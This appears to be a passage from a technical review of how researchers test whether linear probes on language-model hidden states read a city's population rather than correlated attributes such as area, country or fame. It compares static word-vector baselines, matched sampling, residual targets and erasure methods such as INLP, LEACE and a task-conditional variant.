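A stronger test would use one attribute to disturb another. The same group had tried this earlier in 2025 in a Japanese-language paper, *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用*, by 峰岸 (Minegishi), 高木 and colleagues. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a "scaling vector", a direction that raises or lowers numbers whatever the attribute. They trained PLS probes on several attributes together, left one out, and tested whether the probe could rank entities by the missing attribute. It could do so for birth year, death year and area.

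The result for dates is weak evidence, since the training data still includes death year and start of career when birth year is left out. The result for area is more interesting, because most other attributes carry little information about it. However, the paper names only eight of its nine attributes, and if the ninth was population, its natural correlation with area could explain some of the probe's success. The hidden states also came from full questions, so the probe could have been detecting the size of the answer.

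峰岸 and colleagues then placed examples about one attribute before a question about another, such as elevations before a question about a death year. These examples most easily disturbed answers about birth year and death year, which the probes had also predicted well from each other. The two attributes may share a magnitude direction, or a list of birth years may provide information about the period in question. Latitude and longitude showed no shared direction for size in the compressed hidden states, which is evidence against a single direction for every attribute. In the later study, Takagi and colleagues also found no single subspace that represents all numerical attributes uniformly.

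Applying one attribute's probe to another can also miss a shared signal. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary decimal numbers in Mistral-7B, and its R² on numbers in scientific notation was 0.56. A probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimal numbers. Yet a probe trained on both notations had an R² above 0.998. Low contamination between population and area therefore doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. The joint probe doesn't prove that the two notations share a direction, though, because a linear probe can add up two separate directions, one for each notation.

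Attributes can also have similar geometry without sharing a direction. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied plain numbers, durations and distances written in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the hidden states for all three were spaced roughly logarithmically in all 16 of the later layers he examined. He measured the spacing within each kind of quantity, so the result doesn't show that numbers, durations and distances share a direction. Both models also performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, so well-ordered geometry doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

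A single direction may not fully capture how models represent even plain numbers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports neurons that respond strongly to a number's size in all 17 models it examined, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Ranking the neurons by linear correlation with the number found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. A criterion that allowed other patterns also found neurons that respond most to numbers of a particular size. A linear probe for magnitude can easily read the steady neurons, but it would miss much of the information in the others.

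### Later work on the same data

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated Takagi and colleagues' study or published a reply to it. In the closest later work, *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for birth year using Heinzerling and Inui's data. They considered only one attribute, so they did not measure contamination, but they did isolate the effect of the fitting method.

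Ridge regression shrinks weights most along the directions that vary least. Emneby and colleagues show that without this penalty, a principal component of the hidden states that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny accidental covariance with birth year. On 8,000 people, plain least squares fitted birth year with a training mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for a ridge probe. Yet swapping the least-squares direction's value between two people left the model's answers essentially unchanged, while swapping the ridge direction's value moved the answers towards the other person's decade of birth.

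The same hidden states and labels therefore gave one direction that the model responds to and one that it doesn't, depending only on the penalty. This is a good reason to doubt that a probe's properties are properties of the model. The penalty doesn't remove confounding, however. It suppresses components whose covariance with birth year is small and accidental, but a component that holds start of career has a large and genuine covariance, so it would keep much of its weight if it also varied widely.

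## Country, fame and word associations as rival explanations

Takagi and colleagues controlled for one attribute at a time, so a probe that reads a city's country or fame could still show high fidelity for population in their tests. The best evidence on how much such information can contribute to a probe's accuracy comes from work on coordinates and dates, where researchers compared language models with much simpler predictors.

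### Probes for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 models and trained ridge probes to predict coordinates or year of death. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² on held-out names was 0.911 for places and 0.835 for years of death. Small neural networks scored only slightly higher than the linear probes, at 0.926 and 0.839. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly, and called these representations basic ingredients of a world model.

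They also described how a model with no map could produce such scores. Suppose the hidden state has a separate direction for each country, active only for places in that country. The probe learns coordinates from its training labels, so it can give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude, and likewise for longitude. It then puts each place at the centre of its country, using geography stored entirely in the probe's weights and only country membership from the hidden state.

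To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one whole country out of training and applied the probe to places there. The error for each place was the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right position relative to others, but at the wrong coordinates. Leaving out everyone who died in a given century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), though for most centuries the probe could still learn from the centuries before and after. Gurnee and Tegmark call the results weak evidence that the model itself has learned these features. The probe could also place an unseen country roughly correctly by using features for regions that cross national borders.

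### Static vectors as a baseline

Barenholtz repeated the analysis with *static word vectors* in place of hidden states. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers, here 300, that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. When a name had several words, he averaged their vectors. No network processes the name, so anything a probe recovers must come from fixed associations. For example, eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities.

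Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used *entity vectors*, which give each Wikipedia article its own vector. Each is fitted to predict both the words around links to the article and the articles it shares links with. Entity vectors are also static, but each one already identifies a specific place, which a language model has to infer from the name.

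The table compares them with two language models, using the same kind of probe and data split as Gurnee and Tegmark. The last row shows a predictor that receives only an item's true country or century and outputs the average for the training items in that group.

| Source of the prediction | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
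| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 / 0 |

The entity vectors cover only some of the items, and these are easier for every method. On the same items, Llama 2 7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 for coordinates and 0.82 for years of death. So the entity vectors roughly match Llama on dates but not on places, where Llama's median error is about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the entity vectors. The comparison somewhat favours the entity vectors, because they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

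### Order within countries

A city's country alone predicts its coordinates better than the Llama probe does, because differences between countries make up 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude. A high R² is therefore very weak evidence that the probe can distinguish Manila's location from that of any other Philippine city.

*Within-group scoring* measures that directly. It subtracts each country's average true value from its true values and its average prediction from its predictions, then correlates the remainders across all countries. A probe that reads only country scores zero. Llama's probe scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and only 0.12 for years of death when grouped by century. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

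He then removed country information from the hidden states by predicting the states from country labels and subtracting the prediction, a simple case of the erasure methods in the next section. A new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of 0.01 or less. But it scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places *within* countries, much better than the original probe.

These two results are consistent because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a correlation of 0.55 there adds just 0.55² × 0.04, or about 0.01, to R². The order probably improved because the new probe can reduce its error only by ordering places within countries, while the original probe's weights mostly serve to tell countries apart. The hidden states therefore contain finer spatial information that the original probe used poorly.

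Some of that finer information may still be group membership at a smaller scale. About a quarter of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data came with a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so the model can pick up the state from the prompt. Some of the finer information also overlaps with word associations. Removing what the static vectors could predict beyond country lowered Llama's two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

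*Whole-group hold-out* is a stricter test, because the probe can't learn anything specific to the group it is tested on. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation did worse than predicting the average coordinates. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is harsh for coordinates, though, because leaving out the Americas removes nearly all training places at those longitudes. The probe then has to extrapolate, and Llama's median error there was about 150 degrees. With a fifth of the death years left out at a time, the language models had a small but real advantage, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors fell below zero.

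Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on new places and people, can't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations. He doesn't conclude that language models lack such a model. He recommends that researchers report a static baseline on the same items and examine what kind of advantage the language model has over it. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better within countries.

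### The same tests for population

Coordinates and dates were the only properties of places and people that Barenholtz tested, so none of this establishes what a population probe detects. Country should be a weaker rival explanation for population, because large countries have small towns as well as huge cities.

However, the way cities are selected can make country a better predictor of population. A database might list every village in one country and only the big cities of another. Gurnee and Tegmark took their places from English Wikipedia and dropped those with fewer than 5,000 page views over three years, so a town in an English-speaking country probably needs fewer inhabitants to be included than one elsewhere. A researcher should therefore first test how well country alone predicts population, using the average log population of training cities in the same country as the prediction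 for each test city.

To score a probe within countries, a researcher would subtract country averages from the log populations and from the probe's outputs, then correlate the remainders. A probe whose output depends only on country would again score zero. Area can still produce a positive score, because within a country, larger municipalities may also have more people. The researcher would therefore have to subtract country averages from log area as well and control for the remaining differences in area.

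A whole-group hold-out test would train the probe without any Brazilian cities and then use it to rank them by population. Population suits this test better than coordinates because the other countries still include cities of nearly every size, so the probe rarely has to extrapolate. Correlation within Brazil is a better score than R², since the probe might overestimate every Brazilian city's population by the same factor and still rank the cities correctly. A probe that relies on knowing which Brazilian states have large cities would fail, but one that relies on area or fame could pass because both also rise with population in other countries.

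Zhang and colleagues' population probe still predicted well for whole spatial blocks held out of training. Buckmann and colleagues tested their probes for US counties on states absent from training, so neither country nor a memorised state average could explain the probes' accuracy there. Country or state membership is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation in either study. But neighbouring blocks and states have a lot in common, and neither study rules out fame as an explanation.

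In Liétard and colleagues' study, linear probes also predicted city populations best from Word2Vec's static word vectors. Their squared error was 63% lower than with shuffled populations, compared with 40% to 55% lower for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec did worse than the others, with a reduction of 51% compared with 62% to 71%. Word2Vec was trained on 150 billion words of news, about 45 times as much text as BERT, and the linear probes used one untuned penalty for vectors of very different lengths. The results show that word associations can support a decent linear population probe, but they are weak evidence of how a current model would compare.

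*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) also used Word2Vec vectors, but to predict attributes of countries. It measured error as the distance between a country's predicted and true ranks, as a fraction of the ranking's length. The error was 0.07 for coordinates and 0.25 for population, compared with 0.30 and 0.42 for guessing the average. Word associations seem to predict a country's location much better than its population. The same may hold for cities, in which case a language model has more room to beat the word-vector baseline on population than on coordinates.

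Telephone calling codes are an unusually clear case of confounding, because a probe that detects only a country's region can still predict them. The vectors predicted the codes well, with an error of 0.12 against 0.27 for guessing the average, because the codes follow geography: those beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. The numeric codes in the ISO country standard are roughly alphabetical, and for these the vectors did slightly worse than guessing the average.

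### How often texts mention a city

Fame is harder to rule out than country because it rises with population nearly everywhere. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) counted country names in part of the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, and found a correlation of 0.52 between the counts and the countries' populations. They didn't count the names of individual places because too many are ambiguous, such as Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an English word.

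Suppose the correlation between mentions and population is also 0.52 for cities, and that fame and area correlate only through population, at about 0.30. A probe that reads only exact area and exact fame would then have an R² of 0.46 for population. Its fidelity after controlling for area would still be 0.45, although it has no information about population beyond what fame and area supply.

Hidden states contain some information about how common a name is. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found that a country name's frequency in BERT's training text explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens in the name. BERT's vectors for rarely mentioned countries were also slightly more alike, with an average cosine of 0.610 among the rarest tenth and 0.582 among the most common tenth. This difference in similarity is small, but token count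 is easy to measure, and a population probe should have to predict population better than token count does.

Frequency may also affect whether a model represents a fact linearly at all. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's hidden state ("France") to the final hidden state that yields the answer ("Paris"). They used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and measured how often the model switched to another chosen answer. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, they counted how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same stretch of training text.

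The linear map worked better the more often the subject and answer appeared together, with a correlation of 0.82 across relations. The correlation was weaker for mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter version. How early in training this happened made no difference.

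Conversely, a regression estimated how often an answer appeared in the training text from the quality of the linear maps and the model's confidence and accuracy. For relations not used to fit it, the regression came within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than with confidence and accuracy alone. When fitted on OLMo and applied to another model, GPT-J, it did so 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency. Estimates of how often a subject and answer appear *together* were barely better than guessing, and individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression estimated 5,826 from Prince William's hidden state and 131 from Prince Harry's.

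Merullo and colleagues studied names rather than numbers, and their regression used the quality of whole linear maps, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe can read frequency from a single hidden state. It does suggest that population might be represented linearly only for cities whose populations appear often in text. A probe trained on both kinds of city could then read population for Manila but rely on country, area or fame for Altamira. Scoring the probe separately for often and rarely mentioned cities would help reveal this. But a poor score on obscure cities wouldn't prove that the model hasn't stored their populations. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, yet edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time.

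Researchers testing a population probe need to control for how often each city is mentioned, preferably in the model's own training text. They can count mentions for Pythia and OLMo, whose training data is public, and Merullo and colleagues released a tool for searching it. For Llama, whose training text is not public, Wikipedia page views are a rough substitute. Researchers also have to distinguish the town of Fully from the word "fully", and Paris in Texas from Paris in France. They can then add the logarithm of the count to area and country, either in the baseline for conditional probing or among the controls in a partial correlation. As with area, any error in the counts leaves some effect of fame in the probe's output. The most useful cities are those whose fame does not match their size, such as Venice, which is very well known for a city of its size, and the many Chinese cities of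 several million people that English texts seldom mention.

### Word associations as a route to population

A language model may encode population even if static word vectors also predict it well. Language models learn from text, so whatever they encode about Manila's population came from words near its name, including terms such as "densely populated" and "metropolis" as well as the census figure. Accurate predictions from static vectors show that the text contains this information, and a language model could have learned it from the same associations. The static vectors might even encode population in the strict sense used here, because a probe would give different readings for two cities alike in area, fame and country if texts described one as more populous.

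The baseline does undermine the inference that a high score reflects more than word associations. That matters a good deal for Gurnee and Tegmark, who set out to distinguish a world model from superficial statistics. It matters less for a researcher who only wants to know whether population is in the hidden state and needs to rule out area, country and fame. For that researcher, word associations are a rival explanation only when they track area, country or fame.

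Gupta and colleagues point out that a static vector, which summarises a word's typical contexts, can't easily store an exact value for a property. Llama 3 8B, however, gave the exact population of many US counties in Buckmann and colleagues' tests. The model must store those figures somewhere, although the probed layer may contain only rough associations.

Barenholtz also notes that no static baseline can address evidence from interventions. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on what appeared to be spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found that the changes affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geographic information.

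## Breaking the correlation in the data or in the hidden state

Statistical control corrects a population probe's score after training. A researcher can also address the confounding before training, either by choosing training cities whose populations and areas don't correlate, or by editing the hidden states so that no linear probe can read area from them.

### Matched sampling

The simplest way to choose such cities is *matched sampling*:

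1. Take the logarithm of population and of area for every city.
2. Cut each attribute into thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells.
3. Draw the same number of cities from every cell and set some aside for testing.
4. Train the population probe on the rest.
5. Test it on the two corner cells where the attributes disagree, which hold populous cities on little land and thinly populated ones on a lot of land.

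If the logarithms follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.574, 1,000 cities would fill the grid like this:

| | Small area | Medium area | Large area |
|---|---|---|---|
| High population | 37 | 101 | 195 |
| Medium population | 101 | 131 | 101 |
| Low population | 195 | 101 | 37 |

Drawing 37 cities from each cell uses 333 of the 1,000 and discards the rest. Keeping every city and giving more weight to those in sparse cells achieves roughly the precision of a balanced sample of 730. Both methods leave some correlation within each cell. A finer grid would reduce it but leave fewer cities in the corner cells.

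For population and area, the loss of data is tolerable. Wikidata has both figures for 9,722 places, of which about 360 would be in the top third for population and the bottom third for area, and about 360 the reverse. The approach would not work for birth year and start of career. Their correlation is 0.98, so fewer than one person in 100,000 would be in the latest third for one date and the earliest third for the other.

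In the two-attribute model, matching sets r to zero in the training cities. Least squares, ridge and one-component PLS then give area no weight, however noisy the population coordinate is. Because the probe no longer uses the information area carries about population, its R² on ordinary cities falls, from 0.60 to 0.50 when s = 1 and the area coordinate is exact.

The benefit is visible in the disagreeing corners, where the dense city and the sprawling city from the earlier two-attribute example belong. The probe trained on ordinary cities would rank the more populous of the two higher only 58% of the time, compared with 92% for the probe trained on matched cities. A probe that reads only exact area would always rank the less populous city higher.

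Matching can't separate attributes that the model stores in overlapping directions. If the directions for population and area have a cosine of 0.5, one-component PLS on matched cities still responds to area half as strongly as to population. Any mixing that remains after matching can't come from the correlation in the training data, so matching is informative about the model.

Matching has drawbacks besides reducing the sample size. *Confounds in neuroimaging* considers matching men and women on physical strength, which differs greatly between the sexes. Matching would discard much of the data at the high and low ends, so the model would lose power and train on a narrower range. Sampling equally from each cell of the grid preserves the range of each attribute but relies heavily on the few cities in the corners.

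Those cities may also share other attributes. The compact, populous ones will probably be cities like Manila, from densely settled countries, and the large, sparsely populated ones will be places like Altamira. Country could then predict population better in the matched sample than in the full one. In his work on benchmark questions, Braun requires that a person can't tell which of the two sets a question came from by reading its text alone. A similar check for cities is to try predicting population from country, name length and number of mentions within the matched sample, before using any hidden states. If these predict it well, the matching has replaced one confounder with another.

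The opposite design trains only on cities where population and area agree perfectly, then tests on the disagreeing corners to see which attribute the probe followed. The labels can't decide between the attributes, so the fitting method does. In the two-attribute model with exact coordinates, a lightly penalised ridge probe follows whichever attribute the hidden state holds on a larger scale. If the area coordinate is 2a instead of a, the output is

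0.2p + 0.8a

The probe's output depends four times as strongly on area as on population, although the other coordinate gives population exactly. This design can therefore show which attribute is more prominent in the hidden state, but not that population is missing from it.

### Counterfactual sentences and invented places

A researcher can write text with any combination of attributes, including combinations that no real city has. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* did this for grammatical gender and number in Spanish. An algorithm changes the gender of one noun and of every word that has to agree with it, so "el programador talentoso" becomes "la programadora talentosa". Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, context no longer predicts gender, though some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as one in which a man gives birth to six babies.

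Probes for gender scored above 90% on hidden states that summarise a whole sentence. On test data that included the counterfactual sentences, they scored around 60%, close to chance, so they had evidently been relying on context. Adding counterfactuals to the training data raised the scores considerably, but they stayed far below the original level.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. About 80% of the nouns were masculine, so a probe that always predicted "masculine" would also score around 80% on the original sentences and 50% once every sentence had a counterpart of the other gender. A native speaker also judged only 73 of 100 sampled counterfactuals accurate.

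Pairs of sentences can also give a cleaner direction than group averages. The average difference between the hidden states of a sentence and its counterpart was much the same in two collections of Spanish text, while the difference between the masculine and feminine averages varied more. A possible explanation comes from the two-attribute model, where subtracting group averages gives the mixed direction (1, r), while the difference between two versions of a city that differ only in population points along (1, 0).

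The Spanish study left out nouns for inanimate things because a word like "puente" (bridge) has only one gender, so it has no counterfactual. City names have the same problem. "Manila" refers to a city with one population, so changing the population while keeping the name requires putting the new figure in the prompt. The hidden state may then reflect that figure rather than what the model learned about Manila in training.

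Invented places avoid the conflict with what the model already knows. A researcher could make up several thousand names, independently draw a random population and area for each, and write sentences that state both. Population would then be uncorrelated with area, country and fame, except by chance. Braun likewise regards random assignment as the only exact way to make two sets of questions comparable, since matching accounts only for the differences someone thought of.

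A prompt containing these sentences would still test reading. Testing recall would require training the language model on text about the invented places and then probing it on their names alone. This would show whether the model mixes two attributes that were independent in all the training text about those places, but no one seems to have published such an experiment for population and area.

### Training on what area leaves over

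Another way to break the correlation is to change the target and keep all the cities. The researcher regresses log population on log area,

log(population) = α + β · log(area) + residual

and trains the probe to predict the residual. Because the residual has no linear correlation with area, a probe on the gazetteer model's hidden states would score zero.

However, the residual is a different quantity from population. Apart from a constant, it is the log of population density if the slope β is 1, and the log of the ratio of population to the square root of area if β is 0.5. Manila has about 15 times Altamira's population, 900 times its ratio of population to the square root of area, and 55,000 times its density. What the target measures therefore depends on the slope, which can change from one sample of cities to the next.

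A probe might also predict density well because the model has learned which places texts call crowded or remote, without learning how many people live there. For dates, regressing birth year on the year a person's career started leaves a residual close to their age at that time, with the sign reversed. If the dates have a standard deviation of 50 years, the residual's standard deviation is about 10 years.

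The probe also has to use area to predict the residual. With exact coordinates, its weights are (1, −0.574), so its direction points towards places with many people and little land. That direction would be a poor choice for a later experiment meant to change population alone.

A low score is also ambiguous. If the hidden state holds only the sum of population and area, p + a, the best probe for the residual has an R² of 0.21. Conditional probing also gives the probe the area, so the probe could subtract it from the sum and recover population exactly.

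### Regressing area out of the hidden states

Some brain-imaging studies apply the regression to the measurements instead of the target. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* used magnetic recordings of brain activity. It predicted each sensor's signal at each moment from eight confounding variables, subtracted the prediction and decoded from the remainder. For dimension j of a hidden state, the equivalent is

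h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (β̂ⱼ · a + β̂ⱼ₀)

where β̂ⱼ and β̂ⱼ₀ come from regressing that dimension on area. Barenholtz removed country from hidden states in the same way.

The choice of cities used to fit this regression can bias the probe's test score. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, controlled for the length of their names. It fitted the regression on the training items alone, then applied it to both the training and test items. Fitting it on all the items would make the covariance between the edited data and the confounder exactly zero across the whole sample, so any small positive covariance in the training items would be balanced by a negative one in the test items. A population probe could then learn a weak link through area that is reversed in the test cities, which would push its score below the correct value.

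Fitting on the training cities alone can cause a different problem, because the edit adds information about a city's area to its hidden state. Suppose the hidden states contain nothing about area and have 5,120 independent dimensions of equal variance. With 1,000 training cities, every β̂ⱼ will differ slightly from zero by chance, so subtracting β̂ⱼ · a adds a trace of area to every dimension of a new city's hidden state. Together, these traces would let a fresh probe trained on enough new cities predict area with an R² of 0.84, although the unedited states could not predict it at all. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller. With 100 directions of equal variance, the R² would be 0.09.

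*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* suggests useful checks. Its confounders were participants' sex and recruitment site. The study compared regression with two kinds of balanced sampling, which either dropped cases from the larger group or repeated cases from the smaller one. For each method, it tested whether brain scans predicted drinking, sex and site, and whether sex and site predicted drinking.

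For cities, three tests would be enough: predicting population from the hidden states, area from the hidden states, and population from area. Balanced sampling should reduce the prediction of population from area to chance while leaving area readable from the hidden states. Regression should reduce the prediction of area from the hidden states to chance while leaving population predictable from area. If the relevant test doesn't fall to chance, the correction has failed, and the score for population is hard to interpret.

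### Iterative nullspace projection

Erasure methods edit the hidden state without needing the area of each new city. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) does this with a series of probes. The researcher trains a linear probe for area, scales its weights w to length 1, and deletes the part of every hidden state that lies along them:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

If a new area probe trained on the edited states can still predict area, the researcher deletes its direction too, and repeats this until new area probes do no better than guessing.

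This procedure can destroy population along with area. Suppose the hidden state has exact coordinates for both and each round uses a least-squares probe. The first probe puts all its weight on the area coordinate, and the first projection deletes that coordinate. Population is still intact, but its correlation with area is 0.574, so the second probe reads population and the second projection deletes it too. Stopping after one round would have given the right result, but the procedure continues until area is unpredictable.

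Kumar and colleagues prove that the damage can start in the first round. This follows from their result, mentioned earlier, that a classifier can give weight to a correlated property without gaining any accuracy from it. Such a classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the correlated property also separates those examples, giving it a small weight moves them further from the boundary. If the weight is small enough, no other example comes as close as they were, so the margin grows. Training therefore produces a classifier that uses both the concept and the correlated property, rather than a clean one that uses only the concept.

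INLP then deletes a direction that combines the concept with the correlated property. This removes some of the property, leaves some of the concept, and mixes what remains of the two. Later projections can't undo this, and each one shrinks the hidden state further, so enough of them can remove everything.

To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that ignored the concept, which a correct removal method should leave unchanged. In one task, the classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every nonzero correlation they tried between contradiction and negation, but not when the two were uncorrelated. In two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

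Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. The experiment used artificial sentences in which the concept could be changed directly to measure the effect on the classifier. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, removal made a classifier that had not used the concept start to depend on it. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept moved its predicted probability by about 25%.

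A drop in task performance after iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can't show that the model relied on the removed concept, since performance also dropped for classifiers that never used it. The same objection applies to a population probe that does worse after INLP removes area.

As a better test, Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. It looks only at the minority group, the examples in which the usual correlation fails:

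ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|

Acc_f is the accuracy of classifier f on the minority group, and Acc* is that of a clean classifier. Training on a subset in which the correlated label never varies gives an estimate of Acc*. On the artificial sentences, the score correlated at 0.83 with the direct measure of dependence on the concept.

For cities, the minority group is the two corners of the grid where population and area disagree, and the clean probe could be trained on cities with similar areas. The two probes in the matched-sampling example correctly ranked 58% and 92% of pairs from these corners. If the second probe is treated as clean, the first has a spuriousness score of 0.37.

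### LEACE and the ceiling of 0.67

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which finds the edit in one calculation without training any probes. The method is based on a proof that, for a property with several classes, three conditions are equivalent: every class has the same average hidden state, no dimension of the hidden state covaries with the class labels, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. For a numerical attribute such as area, zero covariance guarantees only that no linear probe beats a constant guess in squared error.

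Many edits would achieve zero covariance, including setting every hidden state to zero. LEACE chooses the one that changes the hidden states least, on average:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state. W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that covaries with area after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Area is a single number, so LEACE removes only one dimension.

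INLP and LEACE differed when used to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP harmed BERT's predictions of missing words most when applied at layer 6, while LEACE did the most harm at layer 11. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information because it removed so many dimensions.

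Even when two methods both make a concept linearly unreadable, the choice between them can change how important the concept appears. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an earlier Meta model, raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions made no difference.

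A precise method still can't remove area without affecting population, because the two are correlated. One can write standardised log population as

p = ra + e

where e is the part of population that doesn't correlate with area and has variance 1 − r². After erasure, every linear reading of the hidden state has zero correlation with area. It can therefore correlate with population only through e, which limits its R² to

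1 − 0.574² = 0.67

A hidden state with exact coordinates for population and area reaches this limit. Erasing area with LEACE turns the population coordinate into p − 0.574a, the residual target from before. A probe with an R² of 1 before erasure will therefore score 0.67 afterwards, even if it gave area no weight. The drop shows only that population and area correlate in the data. For birth year after erasing start of career, the limit is 0.04, so even a perfect birth-year probe should lose almost all of its R².

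If a hidden state holds only area, erasing area with LEACE should reduce R² for population to zero. In the gazetteer model, it would fall from 0.33 to 0. But R² would also fall to 0, from 1, if the hidden state held exact population and no area. Its population coordinate covaries with area, and with no area coordinate to subtract, LEACE has to remove the population coordinate completely. R² before erasure distinguishes these two cases, but it may not help with noisier hidden states.

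The guarantee also holds only for the cities used to fit the eraser. With 1,000 cities and more than 5,000 dimensions, the estimated covariances are noisy, so some information about area will remain readable in the hidden states of new cities.

### Erasing area among equally populous cities

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied erasure when the property to erase correlates with the one to keep. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The property to keep was a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the one to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

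They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the hidden states of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, a linear probe for the diagnosis scored 0.907. After LEACE erased linear information about the tube, a new probe scored 0.731. Comparisons between images that differed in whether they showed a tube accounted for 73% of the loss.

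Yet an attacker who knew a patient's diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, using whichever of a linear model and a small neural network did better in validation. He and colleagues prove that if the two properties are correlated and the tube is linearly unreadable overall, any linear reading that still predicts the diagnosis must carry information about the tube within at least one diagnosis group. The same is true of population and area. After LEACE, the surviving coordinate is p − 0.574a, so anyone who knows a city's population can work out its area from that coordinate.

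Their alternative, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), erases only what the hidden states reveal about the tube within each diagnosis group and keeps what the diagnosis itself reveals about it. The diagnosis probe then scored 0.865, recovering most of the loss. The attacker's score within groups was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE.

The same idea can extend to numbers if we apply LEACE to a − rp, the part of area that population doesn't predict. This removes directions that vary with area among cities of equal population. The table gives the best possible R² for population in the two-attribute model before and after each kind of erasure. In the last row, fame has a correlation of 0.52 with population and is related to area only through population.

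| Contents of the hidden state | Before erasure | Area erased | Area erased among equally populous cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact population and exact area | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Exact population only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy population (s = 1) and exact area | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Only the sum of population and area | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact area only | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact area and exact fame | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

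Erasing area among equally populous cities is a better test of what a population probe reads than plain erasure, because it leaves an exact population coordinate unchanged and completely removes a signal that encodes only area. It can't recover population when the hidden state encodes only the sum of population and area. It also doesn't detect a probe that reads fame, and it makes fame look more informative than plain erasure does.

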